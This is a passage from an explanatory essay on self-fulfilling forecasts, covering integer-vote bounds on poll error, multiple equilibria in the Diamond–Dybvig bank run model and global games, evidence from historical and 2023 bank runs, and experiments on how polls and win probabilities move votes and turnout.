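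Barrow's objection can hold in a small electorate. Suppose there are 100 voters with the underdog effect from the example, and A's vote is rounded to the nearest whole number. If the pollster forecasts 48 votes for A, the formula gives 48.6, so A gets 49. If the pollster forecasts 49, the formula gives 48.3, so A gets 48. Forecasts below 48 are also too low, and those above 49 are also too high, so no whole-number forecast is correct. The continuous model does have a correct forecast, about 48.5 votes, but A can't receive half a vote.

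So Durlauf was wrong if he meant that counting votes in whole numbers makes no difference, because it can make an exactly correct forecast impossible. But the best forecast for this electorate misses by only one vote, and a short proof shows how far this result generalizes.

### How large the error can be

Suppose N people vote. The pollster forecasts n votes for A, and A then receives R(n) votes. Both n and R(n) are whole numbers from 0 to N. If raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than J votes, then at least one forecast is wrong by at most J votes.

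The proof follows the forecast error, g(n) = R(n) − n, as the forecast rises one vote at a time.

1. At n = 0 the error is at least 0, because A cannot receive fewer than 0 votes. At n = N it is at most 0, because A cannot receive more than N.
2. If the error is 0 for some forecast, that forecast is exactly correct and the proof is finished.
3. Otherwise the error starts above 0 and ends below it. Somewhere there must be two neighbouring forecasts, n and n + 1, where g(n) is at least 1 and g(n + 1) is at most −1.
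4. Between these neighbours the error falls by R(n) − R(n + 1) + 1. Since R changes by at most J, the fall is at most J + 1.
5. The error falls from g(n) to −1 or lower, which is a fall of at least g(n) + 1. Therefore g(n) + 1 is at most J + 1, and g(n) is at most J.

The same argument shows that the forecast n + 1 is also wrong by at most J votes. Since the sizes of the two errors add up to at most J + 1, the better of the two forecasts is wrong by at most (J + 1)/2 votes. Among the 100 voters, J is 1, and the forecasts 48 and 49 are each wrong by one vote.

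Step 4 also shows that whole votes can prevent an exactly correct forecast only where raising the forecast loses A votes. If a higher forecast never loses A any votes, the error falls by at most 1 each time the forecast rises by one vote. It cannot get from 1 or more to −1 or less without passing through 0, where the forecast is exactly correct. With the bandwagon effect and 100 voters, for example, a forecast of 47 votes produces exactly 47 after rounding. Simon's conclusion therefore still holds for a pure bandwagon effect when votes are whole numbers, even if thousands of people join it at once.

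This proof needs neither continuity nor Brouwer's theorem. But contrary to what Barrow's letter suggests, Brouwer's theorem can still help with separate points if we first join them with straight lines. The resulting curve is continuous, so it crosses the diagonal, either at a whole number or between two neighbouring ones.

Interpolating between whole-number forecasts becomes useful when there are three or more candidates, because a forecast then consists of several numbers and there is no single error whose sign can change. One can divide the possible forecasts into small triangular cells (or their equivalent in more dimensions) with whole-number corners, and define the results between the corners by averaging the results at the corners. Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point of this function. Suppose the results at the corners of a cell differ by at most J votes for any candidate, and the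 corners themselves by at most one. Then each corner of the cell that contains the fixed point is a forecast that misses by at most J + 1 votes for any candidate.

### When a one-vote change moves many voters

The bound is useful only if J is small compared with the electorate. In Palacio-Vera's model, each person has a critical value, the level of expected support among others at which that person's choice changes. If we apply this to an election, J is at most the number of voters whose critical values fall between two neighbouring forecasts.

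Suppose that 300,000 of a million voters would each desert A once the forecast passed a figure of their own. If these figures are evenly spread, J is 1. If they are scattered at random over the whole range, several voters will sometimes share a figure, but the largest group would typically have only five or six members. The best forecast would then miss by at most three votes in a million.

Pollsters lose far more accuracy by rounding. With the underdog effect from the example, a pollster who publishes only whole percentages can announce 48, which produces a result of 48.6, or 49, which produces 48.3. Announcing 48 gives the smaller error, which is 6,000 votes in an electorate of a million. Pollsters wouldn't take an error of that size as proof that accurate polling is impossible.

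J is large when many people react to the same small change in the forecast. Suppose newspapers report only whether A is ahead, and 50,000 of a million voters vote for whichever candidate they read is behind. A receives 520,000 votes if the forecast is 500,000 or lower, and 470,000 if it is higher. Raising the forecast from 500,000 to 500,001 therefore lowers A's total by 50,000 votes. The most accurate forecast is 500,000, which misses by 20,000 votes, or 2 percentage points.

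The pollster can't forecast the winner correctly here, even though many pollsters would be satisfied with an error of 2 points. A loses whenever the pollster puts A ahead and wins otherwise. The bound limits the error in the number of votes, but it doesn't guarantee the right winner if the forecast margin is smaller than that error. If J is 1, this can matter only when the race is within about a vote of a tie.

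Races with three candidates may be especially prone to large jumps. If a tiny change in a poll changes who is in second place, many supporters of the candidate now in third may switch to the one in second, who seems better able to beat the leader. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) studies a fixed, finite electorate in which everyone responds to the same poll. (Duverger's law is that elections won by whoever gets the most votes tend to become contests between two parties.) One round of revised votes usually produced a stable contest between the two poll leaders. But responses that made sense for each voter could also cancel out or overshoot, and repeated polls in close three-way races could make the vote cycle.

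Such cycles don't show that no correct forecast exists, for the same reason that Morgenstern's regress didn't. But they illustrate how a finite number of voters can behave differently from a continuous crowd. In the model that produces these cycles, each voter leaves out their own ballot when interpreting the poll. Leaving out one ballot would make no difference in a continuous model, but here it can lead two voters with the same preferences to respond to the poll in opposite ways.

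Barrow's letter said that he had also wanted to clear up an apparent conflict between Simon's theorem and general arguments by Karl Popper and Donald MacKay against predictions that become part of what they predict. The size of the electorate helps here too. An electorate might consist of one contrary person, who votes for A only after hearing a forecast that A will get no votes. Either possible forecast is then wrong by one vote, which is the whole electorate. For a million contrary people with evenly spread critical values, the proof also gives an error of at most one vote, but that is only one in a million. So a forecast may be bound to fail for an individual who hears it and still be almost exactly right for a large population of equally contrary people.

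### Can mathematics show what is possible?

The bound doesn't answer Aubert's more general doubt that mathematics alone can establish facts about society, even facts about what is possible. He developed this doubt in a 1984 paper on "spurious" mathematical modelling, whose introduction appears in MacTutor's *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling*. He wrote that social scientists envied the success of mathematics in physics and imitated it, and that in many universities the best way to silence a colleague was to mention a deep theorem. He quoted the economist Wassily Leontief's complaint that economic theorists went from arbitrary assumptions to precise but irrelevant conclusions.

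The charge of hiding behind a deep theorem is weak against the election proof, because counting votes one at a time gives almost the same result. Aubert's point about facts is stronger. Under the theorem, a nearly correct forecast exists if a small change in the forecast changes only a few votes, but the theorem cannot show that any actual electorate meets that condition. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote that their own conditions were "normally fulfilled" in the world, a claim that needs evidence about people.

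But Morgenstern's argument was about logic. To refute it, Simon needed only to show that a forecast can influence voters and still be accurate, and a made-up electorate is enough to show that. In the example of 100 voters with the bandwagon effect, 48 people intended to vote for A. A forecast of 47 changes one vote, so A gets exactly the 47 votes forecast. Durlauf's defence is sound on this point.

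Aubert also thought the proof redundant, because everyone knew from experience that published election forecasts sometimes come true. That would be enough to refute the claim that published forecasts always fail. It doesn't show that a forecast can change the vote and still be right, because the voters may have ignored it. Grunberg and Modigliani treated forecasts that voters ignore as a separate case, in which the correct public and private forecasts are the same. To tell the two cases apart after a real election, we would need to know how people would have voted without the published forecast.

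## Why there can be several correct forecasts: the case of bank runs

The 1954 proofs show that at least one correct public forecast exists, but not how many there are. Each crop market had exactly one. There were three, at 0, 54 and 100 percent, in the election where each extra point in the forecast gained A 1.5 points of the vote. When there are several, a forecaster who wants only to be right has no reason to prefer any of them, even though the choice affects what happens.

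### When there can be only one

There is only one correct forecast if the slope of R is below 1 everywhere, so that adding a point to the forecast always adds less than a point to the outcome. Suppose forecasts of 30 and 50 percent were both correct. Raising the forecast by 20 points, from 30 to 50, would then raise the outcome by 20 points too, which is impossible because a slope below 1 would raise it by less.

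Falling curves, like those for the commuters and the crop suppliers, always meet this condition. So does a curve with a mild bandwagon effect, like the one with a slope of 0.3 in the election example. A continuous curve can have several fixed points only if, over some range, people react so strongly that raising the forecast by one point raises the outcome by at least one point.

Even when only one forecast is correct, repeated corrections may fail to reach it, as in the second crop market. If the graph of the outcome against the forecast is a curve, corrections that start close enough to a fixed point will approach it if the slope there is between −1 and 1.

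### Three correct forecasts

Some decisions are ones that people prefer to make together, such as whether to switch to a new messaging service. A forecaster announces the share P of a town that will switch, and everyone believes the announcement. Each person switches if P exceeds his or her own critical value. If many people have critical values near a half and few have values near 0 or 1, the share who switch might be

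R(P) = 3P² − 2P³.

Setting R(P) equal to P and rearranging gives P(2P − 1)(P − 1) = 0, so the correct forecasts are 0, 0.5 and 1. They behave differently when the forecaster starts slightly off and keeps replacing the forecast with the outcome it would produce:

| Corrections so far | Starting at 0.45 | Starting at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
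| 3 | 0.336 | 0.664 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 5 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| 6 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| 7 | 0.017 | 0.983 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The slope of this curve is 6P(1 − P). At the fixed point 0.5 the slope is 1.5, so a small error grows by about half with each correction, which makes this point unstable. At the fixed points 0 and 1 the slope is 0, so small errors almost vanish and both points are stable. The basin of attraction of a stable fixed point is the set of starting forecasts that repeated correction moves toward it. Here the basin of 0 contains every forecast below 0.5, and the basin of 1 contains every forecast above it.

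The economist Philip Dybvig compares this to a ball on a surface, in *Multiple Equilibria* (Dybvig 2023), the written version of his Nobel lecture. A ball in a hollow rolls back after a small push, but a ball balanced on a hilltop keeps rolling.

An unstable fixed point is still a good forecast if people react only once. A forecaster who announces 0.49 instead of 0.5 sees 48.5 percent of the town switch, and misses by half a percentage point. One who announces 0.01 instead of 0 misses by a full percentage point. Instability matters when people keep reacting, for example because they can watch their neighbours switch or because the forecaster publishes a new figure every week.

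### People who copy and people who do the opposite

The messaging example can have several correct forecasts because everyone in it is what Palacio-Vera calls a tracker, someone who copies others. His model also includes hermits, who do the opposite. The slope of the reaction runs from −1 when everyone is a hermit to +1 when everyone is a tracker, and it is zero when the two groups are equally large. If there are any hermits, the slope is below 1 and there is only one equilibrium.

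When there are only trackers, his curve lies along the diagonal, so any forecast that people fully believe comes true. His typical cases include bank runs, asset price bubbles and currency crises.

Both results depend on his assumption that reactions follow straight lines, which he lists among the model's limitations. Everyone in the messaging example is a tracker too, but a forecast of 0.45 fails there even if the whole town believes it. Nor does adding a few hermits necessarily leave only one equilibrium. Suppose a tenth of the town dislikes popular services, and these people's critical values are evenly spread. Then

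R(P) = 0.9(3P² − 2P³) + 0.1(1 − P),

and the correct forecasts are about 12.7, 50 and 87.3 percent. The hermits have pulled the two stable forecasts away from the extremes without removing either. They would have to make up a fifth of the town before 50 percent became the only correct forecast.

### The Diamond–Dybvig bank

In Merton's story, set in 1932, a rumour ruins a sound bank. Cartwright Millingville, the president of the Last National Bank, arrives on a Wednesday to find two dozen factory workers queuing at the tellers' windows, although payday is not until Saturday. The queues grow that day and the next, and the bank fails. Merton was mainly interested in racial prejudice and used the bank as a parable, so he did not work out whether a sensible depositor who knew the bank was sound should join the queue.

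Dybvig and Douglas Diamond did so in a 1983 model, for which they later shared the Nobel prize in economics. Diamond (2007) explains the model with an example in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*. A hundred people each deposit $1. The bank invests the money in an asset that returns $1 per dollar if sold early and $2 if held longer. Twenty-five of the depositors will turn out to need their money early. Nobody knows in advance who they will be, and the bank cannot check who really needs the money.

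The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 do so, it sells $32 of its investments to pay them. The remaining $68 grows to $136, and each of the 75 patient depositors receives about $1.813.

This is a kind of insurance. People who invested on their own would get $1 if they needed the money early and $2 if they could wait, or $1.75 on average. The bank's depositors average only $1.68, but they get more if they need the money early. People who dislike risk enough prefer the deposit.

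But paying $1.28 for something that sells for $1 leaves less for those who wait. If n people withdraw early, each person who waits receives

2(100 − 1.28n) / (100 − n) dollars.

A patient depositor does better to withdraw if this is less than 1.28. Multiplying both sides by 100 − n turns the condition into

200 − 2.56n < 128 − 1.28n,

which simplifies to 72 < 1.28n, or n > 56.25. If 56 people withdraw, waiting pays about $1.29 and is still slightly better. If 57 withdraw, waiting pays about $1.26, and patient depositors should run.

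Suppose someone publishes a forecast of the number of withdrawals and everyone believes it. If the forecast is 56 or lower, only the 25 people who need cash withdraw, and if it is 57 or higher, all 100 depositors do. So the only correct public forecasts are 25 and 100. A forecast of 40, for example, leads to 25 withdrawals. As Diamond points out, even a forecast of 99 fails, because the last depositor would withdraw too.

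The second forecast is much worse for the depositors. In a run, the bank can pay 78 of them in full, after which it has 16 cents left. The depositors receive $100 in total, compared with $168 if the patient ones had waited. Yet no patient depositor can do better by waiting alone, because once the other 99 withdraw, there is nothing left.

The outcome jumps from 25 to 100 between the forecasts 56 and 57, so this reaction function is not continuous, and the 1954 proofs do not cover it. It still has two fixed points, which is possible because continuity is not a necessary condition. The direction of the jump matters. When commuters all abandoned the tunnel at once, the outcome dropped from above the forecast to below it without meeting the diagonal. Here the outcome jumps from below the forecast to above it, and the curve meets the diagonal on either side of the jump.

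The leap takes the place of the unstable fixed point in the messaging example. Dybvig mentions a third equilibrium, in which patient depositors decide at random whether to withdraw. If each patient depositor in a large bank with the same proportions ran with a probability of five in twelve, 56.25 percent of all depositors would withdraw. He and Diamond set this equilibrium aside because it is unstable.

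They also deliberately assumed that the bank's investments carried no risk. Everyone already knew that a bank could fail because its loans went bad. Their example shows that a bank can fail even when its investments are certain to pay off.

Dybvig recalls that his first macroeconomics course treated a model with several equilibria as defective because "you can't do prediction" with it. The complaint is partly right about private prediction, since an observer who knows every payoff in the example still needs to know what the depositors expect of one another. But a public forecaster whom everyone believes can be right by forecasting either 25 or 100, and an AI oracle rewarded only for accuracy would be free to choose either number.

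### Starting and preventing a run

Both correct forecasts are stable. If patient depositors expect 27 withdrawals instead of 25, they still wait, and if they expect 97 instead of 100, they still run. A run starts at a calm bank only if something raises expected withdrawals from 25 to more than 56. Diamond argues that nearly all depositors must see that event and believe that the others have seen it too.

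His example is a newspaper story that a bank is doing badly. The story can cause a run even if many readers know it is inaccurate, because they may expect other readers to withdraw their money. A depositor can therefore help fulfil a forecast of failure without believing it. For the same reason, he suggests that banks should have large lobbies or fast tellers, so that passers-by do not see a queue in the street and conclude that a run has begun.

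A bank can also change the reaction function so that a run is no longer a correct forecast. Suppose it commits to stopping withdrawals after the first 25. Patient depositors will then receive $1.813 whatever the others do, so they have no reason to withdraw early. R is then 25 for every forecast, and a forecast of 100 withdrawals is wrong even if everyone believes it. Deposit insurance has the same effect if the government promises the full $1.28 and $1.813 however many people withdraw. In the model, the bank never has to stop withdrawals and the government never has to pay.

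In practice the number of people who need cash varies, so a bank that stops withdrawals will turn away some people who need it. Dybvig adds that depositors may run to get their money out before withdrawals stop. He prefers insurance, provided it covers deposits in full. When Continental Illinois, a large American bank, got into trouble, many uninsured depositors withdrew their money, and the regulators then covered most of the deposits anyway, so they incurred the cost of full insurance without the full benefit of preventing the run.

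### One equilibrium from slightly different information

In the Diamond–Dybvig model, all depositors know exactly how strong the bank is. Economists later asked what happens when they do not, and whether both forecasts can be correct for every bank or only for some.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, set out a simple framework for the second question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank owes depositors $90 and has $20 in cash and a portfolio of loans. It can repay everyone if the loans bring in at least $70. A run would force it into failure, and a forced sale would lose a fifth of the loans' value, so the loans must be worth at least $87.50 for the bank to cover its debts after such a sale. If they are worth less than $70, the bank is insolvent with or without a run, and if they are worth more than $87.50, it can repay all its depositors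 even if they all run. "It will fail" and "it will survive" are both correct forecasts only when the loans are worth between $70 and $87.50.

For that middle range, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin developed an approach called global games, which Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner applied to banks in 2005. Each depositor receives a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the bank's strength, which can leave only one equilibrium.

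In a simplified version, a depositor gains $1 by staying in a bank that survives and loses $3 by staying in one that fails, so she stays only if the chance of survival is at least 75 percent. She has a private estimate of how large a run the bank can withstand, measured as a percentage of its depositors. Suppose everyone withdraws when their estimate falls below a certain cut-off.

1. Consider a depositor whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off. She cannot tell whether most other people's estimates are higher or lower than hers.
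2. From her point of view, the share of depositors with lower estimates, who will withdraw, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent.
3. If the bank can withstand withdrawals by x percent of depositors, she therefore gives it an x percent chance of surviving.
4. Since she is at the cut-off, she must be indifferent between staying and leaving. That requires x = 75.

When the errors in the estimates are very small, nearly everyone runs on a bank that cannot survive losing 75 percent of its depositors, and hardly anyone runs on a stronger one. A bank that could survive losing 70 percent therefore fails, although it would have survived if people had stayed calm. Panics still occur, but the bank's strength determines when they do, so an outsider who knows that strength and the payoffs can predict them privately. This contradicts Palacio-Vera's conclusion that private prediction is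 generally impossible in a group of trackers.

The argument depends on the ignorance in step 1, which a public announcement can remove. Suppose a respected agency publishes an estimate of the bank's strength. A depositor whose private estimate is at the cut-off can compare it with the published one, and she knows that everyone else can see the published one too. If it is lower than hers, she has good reason to think that most other depositors are more pessimistic than she is.

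With normally distributed errors, and strength written as a fraction from 0 to 1, there is sure to be only one equilibrium if the standard error of the private estimates is at most about 2.5 times the square of the public estimate's standard error. If the public estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, the limit for the private estimates is about 2.5 points. If the agency halves its error to 5 points, the limit falls to about 0.6 points. Above the limit, there can again be several equilibria. A more accurate public report can therefore make the outcome harder to predict, because depositors use it to guess what the others will do.

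Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, object that the prediction is only as credible as its assumptions about who knows what. In a modern run, people learn from official statements, private chats and social media posts, many of which are reactions to the run. It is hard to tell how accurate this information is or how much of it everyone shares.

### What happened to banks that suffered runs

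Correia and colleagues used language models to search American newspapers for bank runs between 1863 and 1934, before federal deposit insurance could affect the results. They found 3,984 runs on individual banks. For national banks, which had federal charters, they could compare the newspaper reports with the banks' balance sheets.

Weak banks were more likely to suffer runs, but strong banks suffered them too, especially after bad news about the economy or other banks. A run on another bank in the same city raised a national bank's chance of a run the following year by about 3.5 percentage points, from an average of 0.4 percent. The balance sheets predicted failures much better than they predicted runs. Given one bank that failed within a year and one that did not, a statistical model based on the balance sheets picked out the failed bank 87 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for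 runs was 69 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Most banks that had a run survived it, though a run raised the probability of failure that year by 38 percentage points. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59 percent of runs ended in failure, while the strongest tenth seldom failed.

The cases closest to Merton's parable are 53 runs on national banks that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion rather than on the state of the bank or the economy. Only about six of these runs (11 percent) ended in failure, and those banks were weak or fraudulent. So a rumour could start a run on a sound bank, but the forecast that the bank would fail was usually wrong.

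That is a serious problem for the simplest reading of the Diamond–Dybvig model, in which a run always ends in failure, but less of a problem for the idea that there can be two correct forecasts. Many sound banks survived because they changed the reaction function partway through, for example by borrowing from other banks or getting more money from their owners. In 28 percent of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank temporarily closed. The evidence is also consistent with runs having caused the failure of banks in the middle range, which were weak but would have survived if depositors had stayed calm. The sample is also small, with only 53 runs, which the researchers classified from press reports.

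The surviving banks still saw their deposits and loans shrink by about 7 percent of their earlier assets, and the contraction lasted more than four years.

All of this evidence comes from the United States. The Cato Institute, a think tank, criticises the Diamond–Dybvig model for turning a legend into mathematics. It quotes the economists Gary Gorton and Andrew Winton: "Panics simply are not a feature of most economies that have banks." If they are right, the model shows that bank runs are possible but not how common they are.

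### The runs of March 2023

In March 2023 depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours. About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so each depositor had reason to worry about what the others would do.

Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used records of payments between banks to identify which banks were losing deposits. They found that 22 banks suffered runs, although only two failed. A few large depositors made most of the withdrawals. Banks with weak balance sheets were more likely to suffer a run, but many banks with similarly weak balance sheets did not.

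The banks that suffered runs were disproportionately publicly traded. The researchers take this as evidence of coordination, since every depositor can see a falling share price and knows that the others can see it too. This fits Diamond's newspaper example and the global-games result about public information. The evidence isn't conclusive, because listed banks may differ from unlisted ones in ways that balance sheets don't capture. The surviving banks replaced the lost deposits by borrowing, as Cipriani and colleagues report, and later by paying higher rates to attract insured deposits.

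The timing also looks like a jump between two equilibria. According to Liberty Street Economics (2024), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the unusual outflows lasted only two days and stopped as abruptly as they had begun. The banks' loans and bonds can hardly have lost and regained value so quickly. But over the weekend between those two days, the US government guaranteed all deposits at the two failed banks, and the Federal Reserve offered new loans to other banks. The runs may have stopped because these measures changed the reaction function, rather than because expectations shifted on their own.

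Rajan and Ruaño tried to reproduce the episode in a simulation, with the language model GPT-4.1 mini playing the depositors. In each round, the model received a description of the bank, the latest withdrawals and the posts of other depositors, and chose whether to withdraw. Rajan and Ruaño based the network of depositors partly on Twitter activity from March 2023. More connections between a bank's depositors made withdrawals more likely and faster, even when the bank itself was no weaker. They found this across 4,900 combinations of settings and random seeds, along with full runs of the language-model version. The risk that trouble at one bank would bring down another rose sharply once the strength of the spillover between them reached about 0.10.

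We would expect a threshold like this near an unstable fixed point, where a small push determines which way the system moves. But the simulation is weak evidence about real depositors. When checked against a laboratory experiment, the language model reacted to risk in the same direction as people, but its reactions varied less. Rajan and Ruaño also scripted part of the stress at two of their three banks and chose the level of withdrawals at which each bank would fail, so it is not very surprising that the banks failed in the historical order.

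### AI-generated rumours

Generative AI makes it cheap to produce the kind of false report that ruined Millingville's bank. In a study published in February 2025, the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed UK bank customers AI-generated content about banks and asked whether they would move their money. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6 percent of the 500 people in the sample said they were extremely likely to do so and 27.2 percent somewhat likely. The two firms estimated that £10 of targeted advertising could move up to £1 million in deposits.

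These are statements of intention, and people often don't do what they tell a pollster they would. The average balance used in the study, £8,267, is also far below the British deposit insurance limit, so most of these customers would have little to lose by waiting. The OECD's *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025), an entry in its AI incidents monitor, classes the study as describing a hazard because no run had occurred.

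Even accurate answers about what each person would do on seeing a rumour would not show whether the rumour could cause a run, because that also depends on how many others each person expects to withdraw. In Diamond's example, patient depositors would wait if they expected 33.6 percent to withdraw. If they expected the "somewhat likely" group to withdraw as well, the total would be 60.8 percent, and they would withdraw too.

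## How much polls and election forecasts move votes

An election has only one correct public forecast if the slope of R, the number of points of the vote a candidate gains for each extra point in the published figure, stays below 1. Researchers rarely report this slope, but several have shown different people different polls and compared their answers. Dividing the difference in support by the difference between the polls gives an estimate of the slope. If people who read that a candidate has 60 percent of the vote are 2 percentage points more likely to support her than people who read 40 percent, the estimate is 2/20, or 0.1.

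### Experiments with invented polls

For *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?* (2014), David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra asked 234 Americans in late 2011 how likely they were to vote for each of three policies in a referendum: cutting troop numbers in Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements and paying for elections with public money. Later in the survey, they told each person that a certain percentage of Americans supported the policy, using a figure drawn at random between 20 and 80, and asked again. Raising the figure from 20 to 80 raised the average answer by 8.1 points, a slope of 0.135. Allowing for sampling error, the slope could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.21.

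The effect was largest for free trade, at 13.5 points, and was not statistically significant for either of the other policies alone. Party loyalty hardly predicted people's views on free trade, and a fifth of people started out almost exactly undecided about it. Across all three policies, the estimates imply a slope of about 0.31 for someone who began at 50 and about zero for someone who was already certain.

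Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2015), in *Hvordan påvirkes vælgerne af meningsmålinger?* ("How do opinion polls affect voters?"), tested how polls about real parties affected 3,011 Danes. Four groups each read a different invented newspaper article about a poll, and a fifth group read nothing. In one article the Social Democrats, a large party then polling at around 21 percent, had gained 5 points, and in another they had lost 5. The other two articles reported a 2-point gain and a 2-point loss for the Conservatives, who were at around 4 percent.

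Among people who read about a Social Democratic rise in the polls, 21.5 percent said they would vote for the party, compared with 18.1 percent of those who read nothing and 15.7 percent of those who read about a fall. A 10-point difference between the polls produced a 5.7-point difference in the vote (before rounding), so the slope was 0.57. For the Conservatives, a 4-point difference between the polls produced a 2.7-point difference in the vote, so the slope was about 0.68.

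These slopes are four or five times the American one. One reason may be that the Danish articles reported a change, with a headline, a graph and comments from a professor, whereas the Americans saw only a percentage. The Danish figures are also imprecise. The significance test for the Social Democrats implies a range of roughly 0.1 to 1.0.

Dahlgaard and colleagues expected a smaller effect in a real campaign. Their participants had to keep the article on screen for at least 30 seconds, and soon afterwards said how they would vote. Most voters never read any particular article, and Danish newspapers printed 358 articles mentioning polls during the 2011 campaign. If a fifth of the electorate read the article and nobody else reacted, a slope of 0.57 among readers would be about 0.11 across the whole electorate.

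The two experiments also differ on whether good or bad news has the larger effect. In the Danish experiment, good news seemed to help a party more than bad news hurt it, but the difference was not significant (Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues, 2017, *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour*). In a working version of the American study, *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?*, low public support put people off a policy but high support did not attract them. Some people in that version saw a policy's probability of passing instead of a poll, and the probability had no effect on their views.

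In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between political groups. Votes for the most popular option rose by 7 percent on average when participants saw polls. This suggests that the bandwagon effect can occur when votes have real consequences, not only in surveys where answers have none. The experiment doesn't give a slope, because it compared seeing a poll with not seeing one.

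### Voters who switch in opposite directions

*Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,007 Poles through the 2019 parliamentary election, in which two parties led the polls throughout. Of the people who intended a month before the election to vote for a smaller party, 22.1 percent switched to one of the two leading parties, while 14.4 percent of those who intended to vote for a leading party switched to a smaller one.

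Despite this apparent bandwagon effect, the leading parties' combined share fell from 64.1 to 62.8 percent, because they had more supporters to lose. About 8 percent of the whole sample moved towards them and about 9 percent moved away. R measures only this net movement, so an electorate can have a slope near zero even if many of its members react strongly to polls.

People who did badly in a quiz about Polish politics were more likely to switch to a leading party, but the desire to belong to a group made no detectable difference. Lammers and colleagues concluded that joining the bandwagon is mostly a shortcut for people who know little and assume the majority is right. Voters who switched to a smaller party tended to care more about equal outcomes.

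Both effects were small, and the researchers counted every switch, whether or not a poll had caused it. They then ran two experiments, on 202 Americans and 200 Europeans. Participants imagined that either 90 or 10 percent of the other voters supported their candidate for the board of an organisation. Those whose candidate trailed were more willing to switch to the leader if they imagined having forgotten the details of the election. Those whose candidate led were more willing to switch to the trailing candidate if they had fairness in mind, though this difference was not quite statistically significant in Europe.

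Dahlgaard and colleagues describe a 2008 review in which Sibylle Hardmeier found significant bandwagon effects in 42 of 45 studies. She also found support for an underdog effect in 14 of 17 studies, but on average it was only a third as large as the bandwagon effect. Dahlgaard and colleagues doubt that such averages mean much, since the studies covered different electoral systems and measured different things. The balance between voters who switch to the leader and those who switch to the underdog could easily differ from one election to the next.

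### Exit polls and real ballots

The best evidence on real voting comes from people who cast their ballots after learning how others had voted. Until 2005, French citizens in the Caribbean and in French Polynesia voted in presidential elections on the same Sunday as the mainland, but several hours later because of the time difference. Many already knew the result from exit polls. A reform then moved their vote to Saturday.

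In *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (2015), Morton, Muller and colleagues compared these western territories with France's eastern ones, which had always voted before the mainland results came out. Turnout rose from 46 percent in 2002 to 65 percent in 2007 in the west, but only from 55 to 64 percent in the east. They estimated that knowing the result had reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. The reform had no significant effect on turnout in parliamentary elections, where the mainland result does not decide who represents a territory.

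They also looked for a bandwagon effect by comparing the leading candidate's margin in the western territories with the margin elsewhere. Before the reform, each extra point of margin elsewhere went with about 1.2 more points in the west, and after it, with about 4 fewer. That change of more than 5 points per point of margin would be an enormous effect if exit polls had caused all of it. But the data cover only 12 rounds of voting, four of them after the reform, and a few unusual candidates could account for the change. The comparison is reasonable evidence that some bandwagon effect existed, but very poor evidence of its size.

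Exit polls had a much smaller effect on turnout in the 2017 presidential run-off, when Belgian and Swiss media published them before French polling stations closed. Grillo and Raiber (2024), in *Exit Polls and Voter Turnout in the 2017 French Elections*, estimate that they lowered turnout by 1.1 points. Only some voters saw these polls, and only late in the day, whereas people in French Polynesia could know the winner from nine in the morning. Grillo and Raiber also found tentative signs of an underdog effect, which may have reduced the winner's margin by up to 1 point.

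Other natural experiments found effects in different directions. *Casting Ballots When Knowing Results* (Araújo and Gatto, 2022) describes how faults in a new fingerprint identity check in Brazil in 2018 delayed some voters until after officials had begun announcing results. Lammers and colleagues report that this study found a sizeable bandwagon effect and no underdog effect. They also cite research on India, where different states banned the publication of polls at different times. That research found that trailing parties did better when voters could see the polls.

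### Win probabilities and turnout

A forecast can change the result without changing anyone's mind if it affects who votes. Since about 2008, forecasters have increasingly published each candidate's probability of winning alongside the expected vote share. The probability is usually much further from 50 percent than the vote share is. With typical polling errors, an expected share of 55 percent can mean an 87 percent chance of victory.

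Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race that gave a candidate's expected vote share (55 percent), probability of winning (87 percent), or both. People who saw only the share expected the candidate to get 56.5 percent of the vote, while those who saw only the probability expected 64.6 percent. Nearly a tenth of those who saw only the probability seem to have mistaken it for a vote share.

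They then had 1,171 people play an election game for money. Each player joined one of two teams and could pay $1 to vote, which improved the team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a randomly chosen vote share and probability of winning. Voting fell by 3.4 percent when the probability was 20 points from even, and by 6.9 percent when it was 40 points from even.

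The estimated effect of the vote share was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but per percentage point it was similar to the estimate for the probability of winning. Probabilities may discourage voting mainly because they are more extreme than vote shares. By these estimates, a forecast of 55 percent of the vote reduces voting by less than 1 percent, while the equivalent 87 percent chance of winning reduces it by about 6 percent.

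Lower turnout gives R a slope only if one side loses a larger fraction of its voters than the other, and the slope depends on which side that is. If both lose the same fraction, their shares stay the same. In the game, it made no clear difference whether a player's team was ahead or behind. Westwood and colleagues suspect that the Democrats lost more voters in 2016, because websites with probability forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences and forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 percent chance of winning. In an extreme case, a candidate might have 52 percent support and a 90 percent chance of winning, with only her own supporters hearing the forecast. If 6.9 percent of them stay at home, her share falls to 50.2 percent.

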